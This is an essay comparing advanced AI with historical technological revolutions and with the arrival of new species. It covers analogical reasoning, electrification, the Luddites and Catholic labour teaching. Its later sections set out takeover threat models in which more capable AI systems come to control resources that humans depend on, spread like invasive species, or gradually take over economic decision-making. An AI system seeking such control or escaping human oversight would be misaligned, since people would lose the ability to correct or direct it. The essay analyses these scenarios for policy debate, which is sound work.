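# Historical and biological analogies for preparing society for advanced AI

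## What an analogy claims, and what makes a change abrupt or irreversible

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work. No society has lived with it yet, so people usually argue about how to prepare for it by comparing it to something they know better. Some compare it to the factory age, when machines took over work that people had done by hand, and recommend retraining, income support and new labour law. Others compare it to an invading people with better weapons and its own plans, and want to keep it away from money, arms and infrastructure until its intentions are clear. Those who compare it to a newborn say that society, as the parent, should prepare itself, since the child will take some of its values from society and change what society cares about. Those who compare it to a pandemic that people can see coming ask for monitoring, stockpiles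 and a willingness to act before the harm is visible.

These recommendations compete for the same money and attention. Retraining does nothing to stop an invasion, and advice on raising children is of little use to people facing one. So it matters what each comparison is right about.

### Source, target and mapping

In an argument by analogy, one thing has features A and B, another has A, and we conclude that the second probably has B too. Philosophers call the familiar thing the source, the unfamiliar one the target, and the pairing of their parts the mapping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that a mapping matches objects, properties and relations one to one but need not match all of them. Someone who compares AI to a pandemic might pair the virus with an AI system, infection with the copying of that system, and the health agency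 with a regulator. Immunity after recovery may have no counterpart in AI, and whether that matters depends on what the person wants to conclude.

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different elements. For example, pressure drives water through a pipe against resistance much as voltage drives current through a wire, even though water and current have little else in common.

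People are not good at finding this kind of likeness unprompted. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino, who gave participants scenarios that paralleled scenes in films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them to make a persuasive analogy. Seventy percent drew on the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when the surface resemblance was low. Someone thinking about a new machine may therefore first compare it to an old machine just because both are machines.

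Arguments by analogy also differ in how much they try to establish. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. He concluded only that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they might have inhabitants, which means that the idea deserves consideration. Claiming that an idea is probable requires much stronger support, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises distinguishing the two claims. In many disputes about AI analogies, it seems that one person offers an analogy to get a possibility taken seriously and the other attacks it as a forecast.

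### Hesse, Bartha and the Moon

In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a way to tell good analogies from bad ones, using terms she took from John Maynard Keynes. Her simplest example, which Bartha (2015) reproduces in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, is about someone who wonders whether humans live on the Moon.

| Feature | Earth (source) | Moon (target) | Hesse's term |
|---|---|---|---|
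| Shape | spherical | spherical | positive analogy |
| Air | atmosphere | no atmosphere | negative analogy |
| Inhabitants | humans | not known | neutral analogy |

The positive analogy consists of the known likenesses and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of the features of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target, and the conclusion of the argument is always one of these. Investigation gradually moves them into the positive or negative analogy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which worked well for hydrogen. When physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron, the likenesses they had not yet tested turned out to be differences.

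Hesse set three conditions for an acceptable argument from analogy. The source and target must share some observable properties, the features of the source must be causally related to each other, and no essential feature of the source may be among the known differences. The argument for people on the Moon meets only the first condition. It fails the second because being round does not cause a planet to have inhabitants, and it fails the third because the Moon lacks air, which helps to keep inhabitants alive.

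Hesse's conditions are a little too strict, though, because her causal condition would rule out an argument that led Benjamin Franklin to a correct prediction. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the colour of the light, the crooked path and the power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory fluid, so Franklin guessed that it would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to pointed metal.

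Paul Bartha, a philosopher who has studied Hesse's account in detail, therefore loosens the causal condition. He requires a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and the further feature inferred in the target. This connection, which he calls prior association, may be a cause, a proof, a function or a strong correlation. He also requires potential for generalisation, meaning that there is some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it. In the simple schema above, the source must have both A and B, and A must be connected to B.

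People have drawn several conclusions from comparing the Moon with the Earth, and these show how this requirement works. The argument that the Moon has inhabitants fails because there is no connection between roundness and life. Galileo's 1610 argument that it has mountains is much better. Through his telescope he saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew and then merged with it. On Earth, the rising sun lights the peaks while the plains are still dark. The connection is geometric, since a tall opaque object catches grazing light before the ground around it does, and Galileo knew of nothing on the Moon that would prevent this. He calculated a height of about four miles for the tallest peak, which Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, judges to compare well with modern figures. The Moon's large depressions also look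 like the basins of seas, but they are dry. A basin on Earth is a sea because water fills it, and the look of a basin is no evidence of water.

The same source and target produced one true conclusion and two false ones. The useful question is therefore what produced, in the source, the specific feature that somebody wants to carry over. General questions such as "Is the Moon like the Earth?" or "Is AI like a pandemic?" are not worth answering.

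Counting likenesses is therefore a poor way to judge an analogy. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, and by analogy simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But ancient Mars was probably the better home for life, because cold makes survival harder. The added likeness makes the conclusion less likely. Counting differences is a poor test too, since a critic of an AI analogy could list twenty differences and most of them may have no bearing on the conclusion.

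Norton thinks that even Bartha's conditions rely too heavily on general rules. In his view, a fact about the world justifies each good analogical inference, and no schema can supply that fact. Galileo's inference was justified because straight rays of light cast shadows on the Moon as they do everywhere else. The Earth was a convenient illustration, but Galileo could equally have pointed to a head turning towards a lantern in a dark room, where the tip of the nose lights up first.

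This seems right about Galileo, but it implies that once people who argue from analogy can state the connection, they hardly need the familiar case. Matthew Barnett, a critic of AI analogies, objects that people use them in place of evidence about AI itself. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Norton's approach helps least where nobody knows the underlying fact. This is true of advanced AI, since no one can state a law that covers both the spread of steam power and the spread of machine intelligence. Until somebody can, the best available test is probably Bartha's pair of questions: what produced B in the source, and would the same cause operate here?

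### Metaphors and reference classes

People often call a comparison an analogy when it is something looser, or something stricter.

To use a metaphor is to talk about one thing as if it were another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor*. When Romeo calls Juliet the sun, he does not mean it literally. Bartha distinguishes analogies, which list their similarities explicitly, from metaphors, which are evocative and open-ended. He adds that metaphors still shape inferences. A minister who hears every week that AI is "spreading like a virus" may come to favour containment without having weighed an argument for it.

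A reference class is a set of past cases gathered by a stated rule. A forecaster counts how often something happened in those cases and uses that frequency as a starting probability for the new case. *Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies risks from AI, criticises people for sometimes describing plain reasoning by analogy as the use of a reference class, which has to meet a much higher standard.

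The pandemic comparison can take three forms. "AI is a contagion" is a metaphor. An analogy would run like this: governments that waited for visible deaths before acting on an epidemic acted too late, because infections had been multiplying unseen; harm from AI could also multiply unseen; so governments that wait for visible harm from AI may also act too late. Researchers can test that argument by checking whether AI harm does multiply unseen. For a reference class, a forecaster would have to write down a rule, such as every new technology that a panel of scientists publicly called dangerous, find all the cases that fit, including those where no serious harm followed, and report the share in which it did.

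The count is more objective than the analogy in one respect, because the rule stops the forecaster from picking only the cases that suit him. But somebody still has to choose the rule. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in remarks reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), gives the example of a film director's new project, which could be classed with the director's earlier films or with other films of the same genre. He says there is no single answer and suggests, as the advice he would expect from the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, looking at more than one class. If the figures agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they disagree, the forecaster has more thinking to do. The problem is worse for advanced AI. If AI differs from every technology in the class by more than those technologies differ from one another, the frequency may be of very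 little use for forecasting AI, and the forecaster has to argue by analogy again.

### Abrupt and irreversible change

Franklin ended his list of similarities between lightning and electricity with "Let the experiment be made." A weak analogy would have done him little harm, because he could test it. A society reasoning about AI would also like to try a policy, see what happens, and correct it. Whether it can depends on the kind of change it faces.

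A change is abrupt when it moves faster than the people and institutions it affects can adjust. It is irreversible when undoing it is impossible or would take more than the people affected could bear. Both definitions depend on who is affected. A harvest that fails in a single season is abrupt for a village with no stores but may be manageable for a state with granaries and ships. Both are also matters of degree, so the four boxes below are better read as extremes than as separate categories.

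| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Industrial chemicals thinned the ozone layer over decades, and a treaty of 1987 began to turn the damage back | Farming spread over thousands of years, until populations outgrew what foraging could feed |
| Abrupt | Ash from an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace for several days in April 2010 | Measles reached Fiji in 1875 and killed around a fifth or more of the population within months |

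To learn by trial, people need either time to notice a mistake while the change is still under way or a way back afterwards. With the ozone layer they had both. Governments found the limits in the 1987 treaty too weak and tightened them within a few years. Airlines and regulators had no time when the ash cloud arrived, but they did have a way back. Regulators first kept aircraft out of any ash at all, saw that this grounded almost everyone, and within days switched to a limit based on ash density. Early farmers had many harvests in which to drop a bad crop or copy a neighbour's better method, but their descendants were too numerous to return to foraging.

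Fiji had neither. A returning chief's party brought the infection by ship from Sydney. Chiefs from across the islands came to meet them, and the guests carried the disease home to people who had never been exposed to it. By the time anyone could see that the gathering had been a mistake, it could not be corrected. The colonial government learned from the outbreak and protected later Fijians by quarantining ships, but this came too late for those who had died.

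Changes that are both abrupt and irreversible deserve separate treatment because societies have to prepare for them before there is evidence to show which preparations are right. Other changes are also dangerous, and a slow one can pass the point of no return just as surely as a fast one if nobody uses the extra time to watch and respond. Fiji could at least apply its lesson in later years and share it with other islands. If a change reached every society at once and none could undo it, no society could benefit from what the first mistake taught.

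By late 2026, the target of these comparisons can be partly observed. Companies sell AI systems that write software and use other programs to carry out tasks with many steps, and some say openly that they intend to build advanced AI. How advanced AI would affect work, government and security still belongs almost entirely to the neutral analogy. Laws, trained inspectors and monitoring systems can take years to put in place, so governments must choose among the comparisons before anyone can check them.

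## The view that earlier technological revolutions are the best guide

Steam, electricity and computing each took decades to change how most people worked. In that time, workers learned new trades, firms reorganised, and governments wrote safety rules and labour laws. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies, because they spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions. Many people who study them expect AI to follow the same course, so they think regulation, retraining, insurance and the courts will be enough if governments use them well.

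Supporters of this view also point to past predictions. The IMF (2025) notes that steam-powered machinery and, later, information technology raised hopes and fears as far-reaching as those about AI. This is weak evidence on its own, because mistaken predictions about earlier technologies don't mean that predictions about AI are mistaken. A stronger case would explain why earlier technologies spread slowly and show that the same causes still operate.

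### From invention to everyday use

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, that this requires no drastic policy or technical breakthrough, and that the large economic effects will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean minor. They separate four stages of AI progress that people often treat as one.

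| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Some knowledge comes only from trials on people or organisations |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Products must work reliably where mistakes are costly |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | People need time to learn it and change their habits |
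| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Firms, professional norms and laws may have to change |

Self-driving cars show the delay at the second stage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Cars improve in a similar loop: better cars can drive in more conditions and so collect better data. But that loop took more than two decades, because a car that makes mistakes while learning can kill somebody, so developers could expand testing only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever errors have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the setting.

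Narayanan and Kapoor's hospital example is a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on the doctor's own diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

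Better models may fix many of these faults, but the argument does not depend on AI staying weak. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) expects slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so it argues that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the view. Kapoor and Narayanan's later writing is consistent with this. In May 2026, in the newsletter they named after the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they and their colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Even so, they counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

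This makes the view hard to refute with a laboratory demonstration. Evidence for or against it has to come from how people use AI and from what happened with earlier machines.

### Forty years of the dynamo

The main historical evidence comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), in which the economist Paul David tried to explain why measured productivity was growing slowly while microelectronics and other technologies were advancing quickly. He compared the computer with the dynamo, which generates electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in New York in 1882, but the productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear in the statistics. In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving machinery in American factories, and their share reached half only around 1920.

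A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft. Belts carried power from the shaft to the machines, so the machines had to be close to the shaft. Owners who only replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. That required new buildings, different hiring and training, and workers with more freedom to make decisions. Firms had to find out by trial what worked. An owner whose old factory still worked well also had good reason to wait until it wore out.

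Only some of the causes that delayed the payoff from electricity would also delay the payoff from AI. Firms had to install wiring and motors before they could use electricity, whereas they can use AI through computers and networks they already own. But they still have to redesign the work. The history of electrification therefore gives reason to expect a delay, but little reason to expect one of forty years. The economist Paul Krugman calls electrification a good precedent and notes that it helped economists predict the late payoff from information technology. He gives equal weight to the great productivity boom after the Second World War, which did not come from radical new technologies, and to the boom from information technology, which faded disappointingly early.

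Observers disagree about how quickly people are adopting AI. Anthropic (2025), which sells AI systems, reports that 40 percent of US employees used AI at work, up from 20 percent two years earlier, and that the internet took about five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure hours of use. A survey from August 2024 found that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They add in their guide that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day. Among US firms, *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found slow but steady uptake by a small minority, which fits the flat early part of the S-shaped curve that new technologies usually follow.

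All these figures come from 2024 and 2025. They cannot show how long adoption will take, because an S-curve that takes ten years and one that takes forty both begin with a few people making light use of the technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI feels faster. They first put this down to bias, but now think there is a real reason for it. People who got the internet in the 1990s could put off the decision, and they had usually waited for computers to become cheaper and practised at work or at a friend's house. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so everyone has to decide immediately whether to use it, even if most decide not to.

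The more serious challenge comes from people who expect AI to spread rapidly as it improves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that they think a highly capable system might adapt itself to each organisation, solve its own deployment problems and learn on the job, whereas a dynamo could not redesign the factory around it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the technology. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain, and more capable AI would not by itself get the institutions involved to agree on a replacement. This reply is convincing for aviation and medicine, but less so for trades with few rules, where a new firm built around AI could take customers from older firms without waiting for them to reorganise.

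### What the authors have conceded

In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves repeatedly. They still doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because a better design does not remove outside obstacles. But they say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale. In that case, a government that had relied entirely on their view would get little protection from any parts of it that were still right.

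Kapoor and Narayanan described a second limit in May 2026, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreed with them about jobs. Unemployment was below 5 percent, and even occupations that looked easy to automate had rising employment and wages. But he thought that AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that their argument about misuse, unlike their argument about jobs, does not depend on slow diffusion, because an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. The danger of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning defences spread throughout society. Governments that neglect this may have to adopt controls that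 are more burdensome and less effective.

This concession greatly limits the comparison. The example of the dynamo gives some support for patience about employment but none for patience about cyberattacks.

### How large a change to expect

Some who reason from past technologies expect much less of AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published one such argument in 2025, *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*. The paper traces AI's ideas back through the machine learning of the 1950s and the neural networks of the 1940s to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, and credits the recent advances to more data, faster processors and cheap cloud computing. It argues that AI probably won't match electricity and will struggle to match what the internet did between 1995 and 2020. It therefore concludes that evolving rules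 and practices should be enough.

However, a technology's long history is weak evidence of how large its effects will be. Franklin compared lightning with laboratory electricity more than 130 years before Edison's station opened, and electricity still transformed daily life once it arrived. ITIF argues more convincingly that no sharp boundary separates today's AI from AI with general abilities, so there may never be a single moment when the world agrees that general AI has arrived.

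An essay from the R Street Institute, another Washington think tank, uses two invented lives to illustrate how much AI might change society. Thomas Avery is born in 1865 on a Georgia farm with mules and an open cooking fire, and dies in 1945 in a world of electric light, aeroplanes and the atomic bomb. Mary Gonzalez lives from 1945 to 2025. She sees the civil-rights movement, the internet and the first years of AI, but she has cars, large companies, public high schools and near-universal wage labour throughout. The essay argues that existing policy can cope with changes like those in Mary's life, while nobody can plan for a singularity, a change so complete that human affairs as we know them could not continue. It therefore focuses mostly on the intermediate case, a change like the one Thomas lived through, which would alter the structure of society within one lifetime.

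R Street finds two clear precedents. The Black Death killed between 30 and 50 percent of England's population and left labour scarce. The Statute of Labourers of 1351 tried to freeze wages and punish people who changed jobs, but officials could not enforce it, and serfdom gradually collapsed. In the late nineteenth century, electricity and the combustion engine let industry move away from rivers and coalfields, made workers keep to the clock, and led governments to take charge of pensions and schooling. In both cases, people gave up a basic assumption about how society worked, the rhythm of their days changed, and the state took on a new purpose. R Street sees none of these three changes in AI so far, and recommends humility and patience in making laws.

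According to the essay, the most important effects of structural changes usually appear in third- and fourth-degree consequences, and first instincts about what to regulate are often mistaken. This is a good reason not to regulate hastily, but it also means that the signs R Street is waiting for may appear only once the change is well advanced.

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, the computer engineer Masoud Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and with personal computers, the internet and smartphones for the way it is spreading. He thinks all three comparisons hold at once and that each has different implications for governments. The nuclear comparison calls for strict safety checks, and the industrial one for training, infrastructure and competition policy. The third gives them reason to expect a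 few dominant companies and less privacy. Mass production left cheap standard goods and expensive handmade ones, with little in between, and he expects AI to have the same effect on drafting and analysis.

Makrehchi argues that history contains no true singularity, because even the most disruptive changes eventually became governable. His list includes the Black Death and the exchange of people, crops and diseases that followed Columbus's voyage of 1492. Both left governable societies behind, but they also killed a very large share of the people they reached, and only the survivors could judge whether the changes had become governable.

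His five tests for whether AI is breaking with the past are more useful, since they say what would count against the comparison:

- Does AI performance still follow predictable trends?
- Do people still oversee the improvement of AI systems?
- Do audits and incident reports still reduce harm?
- Do computing power, energy and data still limit what AI can do?
- Do labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years, or does change overwhelm them within months?

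The last test sets a high standard, because Britain did not adapt to the Industrial Revolution within years.

### Engels' pause and the Luddites

The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker rose by about 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12 percent. He called this gap "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of England's industrial workers in 1845. On Allen's figures, the pause lasted about sixty years, longer than most British people lived at the time. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by about 123 percent compared with about 90 percent. Other historians, such as Gregory Clark, think that wages began to rise earlier, so the depth of the pause is disputed.

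His explanation is that new machinery raised the demand for capital when savings were scarce, so profits rose at the expense of wages. Owners reinvested the profits, and once enough capital had accumulated, wages began to keep up with output.

Averages obscure how much some workers lost. The Luddites were skilled textile workers who broke machines in Nottinghamshire, Yorkshire and Lancashire from 1811, in the name of a probably fictional leader, Ned Ludd. They did not oppose all machinery. Nottinghamshire's stocking knitters had worked on frames for generations, and mostly attacked those of employers who cut rates or made shoddy goods. Yorkshire's croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, fought the shearing frame because it threatened their entire trade, which they lost. Handloom weavers lost their trade more slowly, with weekly earnings falling from more than 20 shillings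 in the early 1800s to under 10 by the 1830s.

Many of these workers had tried legal means first. But in 1809 Parliament repealed the old laws that restricted machinery in the woollen trade, and the Combination Acts already prohibited unions. When the attacks on machines spread, the government sent some 12,000 soldiers and in 1812 made machine-breaking punishable by death. The authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813. A bill to regulate the knitting trade passed the House of Commons in 1812, but the House of Lords rejected it.

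So the people who first needed today's familiar means of adjustment did not have them. Parliament legalised unions in 1824 and created factory inspectors in 1833, too late for most croppers. Defenders of the comparison can fairly reply that today's workers start with unions, schools, unemployment insurance and the vote, and that few careful defenders promise a painless change. The economist Diane Coyle, in Project Syndicate's *Will the AI Revolution Lead to Greater Prosperity?*, writes that technological advances rarely raise living standards immediately and often cause profound disruption. The lesson from Britain would then be to share the gains early through politics, though the record also suggests that people losing their trade may have too little power to bring this about.

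### From *Rerum Novarum* to *Magnifica Humanitas*

The Catholic Church centres its own comparison on this unequal power. In 1891 Pope Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, a letter on the condition of industrial workers. He rejected socialism and defended private property, but he also held that employers owe a wage that a frugal worker can live on, that workers may form associations, and that the state has a particular duty to protect the poor. Shortly after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, and he described AI as part of another industrial revolution.

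His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) uses two images from the Bible, Babel and Nehemiah. In Genesis, the people of Babel set out to build a tower to the heavens and make a name for themselves, and God confuses their language and scatters them. Nehemiah, an official at the Persian court, returns to Jerusalem and organises the inhabitants to rebuild its ruined walls, many working on the stretch beside their own house. Both stories are about building, but they differ in whom the work serves and who takes part.

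The Church's comparison is mainly about what a society owes workers during such a change, so it does not depend on AI spreading at the same pace as steam power. But two of Leo XIII's remedies, a living wage and workers' associations, protect people whom employers still need.

### Whether there will be other work

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people with others that no machine could do. Farm workers moved into factories, and later generations moved into offices, but horses had no other work to move to. Advanced AI might do both the new office jobs and the old ones. Allen's account of the recovery makes this more worrying, because it attributes the rise in wages after 1840 to accumulated capital that needed workers to operate it. If the capital could do the work itself, accumulating more of it need not raise wages. The Economist's *The AI boom*, which generally looks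 to history for guidance, accepts that a technology able to handle almost any task a typical person can do would bring humanity into "uncharted economic territory".

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that when machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do, including some that do not exist today. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI. Radiology provides some evidence for their view. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models and employs 55 percent more radiologists than it did in 2016.

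This shows that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and that predictions of replacement can be badly wrong. But those models do narrow tasks, so the case is weak evidence about AI that could also do the rest of the job. Jobs controlling AI would also last only as long as people could judge its work and the law or customers required them to.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other answer is to limit how far ahead they look. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they say, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world might look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They likewise describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today and people still control it, and they say they do not know what comes after. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, questions the word "normal" because the view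 seems to allow for AI that could substitute for humans in much of what they do within a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor now say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Past revolutions may be a good guide for as long as people remain in control and have other work to go to, but the history of steam and electricity cannot be used to predict how long that will be.

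## The view that advanced AI resembles the arrival of a new species or people

Steam engines and dynamos had no plans of their own. People who think advanced AI will pursue goals therefore look for different precedents, in which a more capable party turned up among a less capable one. Their examples include humans among the other apes, Spaniards among the Aztecs and a foreign plant on an island. The argument has four premises:

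1. When two parties need the same land, resources or institutions, the more capable one usually ends up controlling them.
2. The fate of the less capable party then depends mostly on what the other one wants.
3. The less capable party cannot take control back.
4. Advanced AI could be more capable than humanity in the ways that matter for control.

If all four hold, people have to either make sure that AI systems have acceptable aims before the systems become that capable, or not build them.

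The historical and biological cases can support only the first three premises. For the fourth, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) explains the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The paper argues that nothing stops AI progress at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. Go has fixed rules and a small board, so this example shows how quickly AI can pass human skill at a task, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI could control an economy or an army.

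### The gorilla problem

An adult gorilla is far stronger than a person, but gorillas now survive only where people let them, and they have no say in the matter. Farmers and loggers have cleared much of their forest. But mountain gorillas have increased from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000, largely because governments guard their parks and vets treat sick animals.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), calls this the gorilla problem. He asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy once the world contains machines much more intelligent than they are. (Some writers also use human evolution as a model of how training an AI could go wrong, which is a separate comparison.)

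Individual cleverness only partly explains this control. A lone person without tools is no match for a gorilla, and humans probably had little effect on gorillas for most of the time both have existed. People also built up knowledge over generations and learned to work together in very large groups. AI systems might have these advantages to a greater degree, because companies can run many copies of a system and the copies can exchange what they learn. But humans never needed gorillas for anything important, whereas AI systems need people to run power stations and make chips. The comparison fits only if AI can eventually do without that help or can get people to keep providing it.

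Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, rejects the first premise. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate published by Shapira, Korman said that humanity could easily defeat "a country of Einsteins in a data center". He expects serious security failures, but he thinks they will give people many chances to learn, fight back and stop risky development. Shapira answered that a billion minds running at ten times human speed could take over the world. They disagree partly about how large the gap in capability will be, and the gorilla comparison doesn't show that.

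The second premise allows for good outcomes. The Sentinelese, who live on a small island in the Bay of Bengal, have killed outsiders who came ashore. India could easily overrun them, but it forbids people to approach the island. As some people point out, this shows that a much stronger party need not be dangerous. It also fits the premise, because the Sentinelese are safe as a result of what the Indian government wants.

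In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers a stronger party that does want to help. He imagines that ants had somehow given humans the aim of serving them, and he describes the results through fictional memoirs by the humans. In the first, humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, as the ants would wish, but they never study disease, so they don't know what to do when the colonies start dying. In the second, humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies. In a later one, humans discover that a fungus is killing the ants but may take only actions that ants would recognise, so they can steer an infected ant away from the nest but cannot make an antifungal.

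Conitzer concludes that instructions phrased in the weaker party's concepts seem either to rule out most of the help or to permit things the weaker party could not have foreseen. This follows only if the gap is as wide as that between ants and people. A doctor can explain infection to a patient who knows no biology, though not to an ant, and AI systems already use human language. Conitzer accepts that many alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, may have a smaller gap in mind.

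### The message from space

In his other comparison, which is about preparation, Russell imagines that a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends back an automatic out-of-office reply. He thinks such a message would actually cause pandemonium, yet many researchers expect AI to surpass humans on a similar timescale and the response has been mild. *You can't unplug the future*, a guest column in the Adirondack Daily Enterprise, shortens the wait to three to five years and says the world would mobilise overnight.

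The alien arrival is imaginary, so it provides no evidence about how newcomers treat their hosts, and Bartha's question about what produced the outcome has no answer. The analogy can still test whether a person's views are consistent. Someone who would want governments to prepare for aliens of unknown intentions should either want the same for AI or explain the difference.

There are at least two reasonable answers. One is to doubt that the message is genuine, which amounts to not believing the forecasts about AI. The other is that the aliens are coming whatever humanity does, whereas companies could decide not to build the AI. Russell's own work on keeping AI under human control relies on this difference, since nobody could redesign the aliens before they landed.

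### Plants, snakes and oxygen

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control superintelligence, compares releasing it to creating a new plant species and throwing it into the wild. According to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise column, he means that it might coexist with everything else or choke everything else out.

Introduced species have often devastated ecosystems that were not adapted to them. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which had evolved without such a predator and had no defence against it. The snake did this without a plan or any relevant advantage in intelligence. The comparison supports the claim that something that copies itself can do permanent damage without a plan if nothing around it is adapted to it. This claim is weaker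 than the one the gorilla problem supports, but it needs fewer assumptions. A self-copying computer program would fit this description long before it was more intelligent than people.

Ecologists can roughly estimate how often introduced species become harmful, which is not possible for most of these comparisons. By an old rule of thumb, about one in ten imported species appears in the wild, one in ten of those establishes itself, and one in ten of those becomes a pest. Later studies found much higher rates for some groups, such as mammals and birds, but most arrivals still do little harm. People have also reversed some invasions, for example by clearing rats from the island of South Georgia. This is much easier on an island, or soon after the arrival, than on a continent where the species has already spread. AI systems can spread through networks far faster than animals can spread over land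 or water, but people can also search computers more thoroughly than forests.

The Great Oxidation Event is the largest of the biological cases. More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight and water, were releasing oxygen as waste. Iron in the sea and gases from volcanoes absorbed the oxygen at first, but when they could no longer absorb it all, it accumulated in the air. Animals later came to depend on oxygen, but it was toxic to many of the microbes then alive. Their descendants now live mainly where oxygen does not reach, such as in deep mud and animal guts. It is uncertain how many kinds died out, because microbes leave few fossils.

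By analogy, AI could remake the environment that everyone shares simply by doing well in it. The process is evidence that such a change can be irreversible, but it took many millions of years, so it doesn't suggest that the change will be abrupt.

An economy might change in a similar way. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus* imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture better than any human competitor. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. When the same thing happens across the economy, markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. This could happen without any AI system being hostile or any government losing a war. It is harder to dismiss than conquest because a company might choose every step for ordinary commercial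 reasons.

### Two organisms that became one

Biology also has a hopeful precedent in the origin of mitochondria, the small structures that supply most of the energy in nearly all animal and plant cells. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell between one and two billion years ago. Over time most of the bacterial genes either disappeared or moved into the host cell's nucleus, until neither partner could live without the other. Biologists call this kind of change an evolutionary transition in individuality, because natural selection comes to act on the combined organism.

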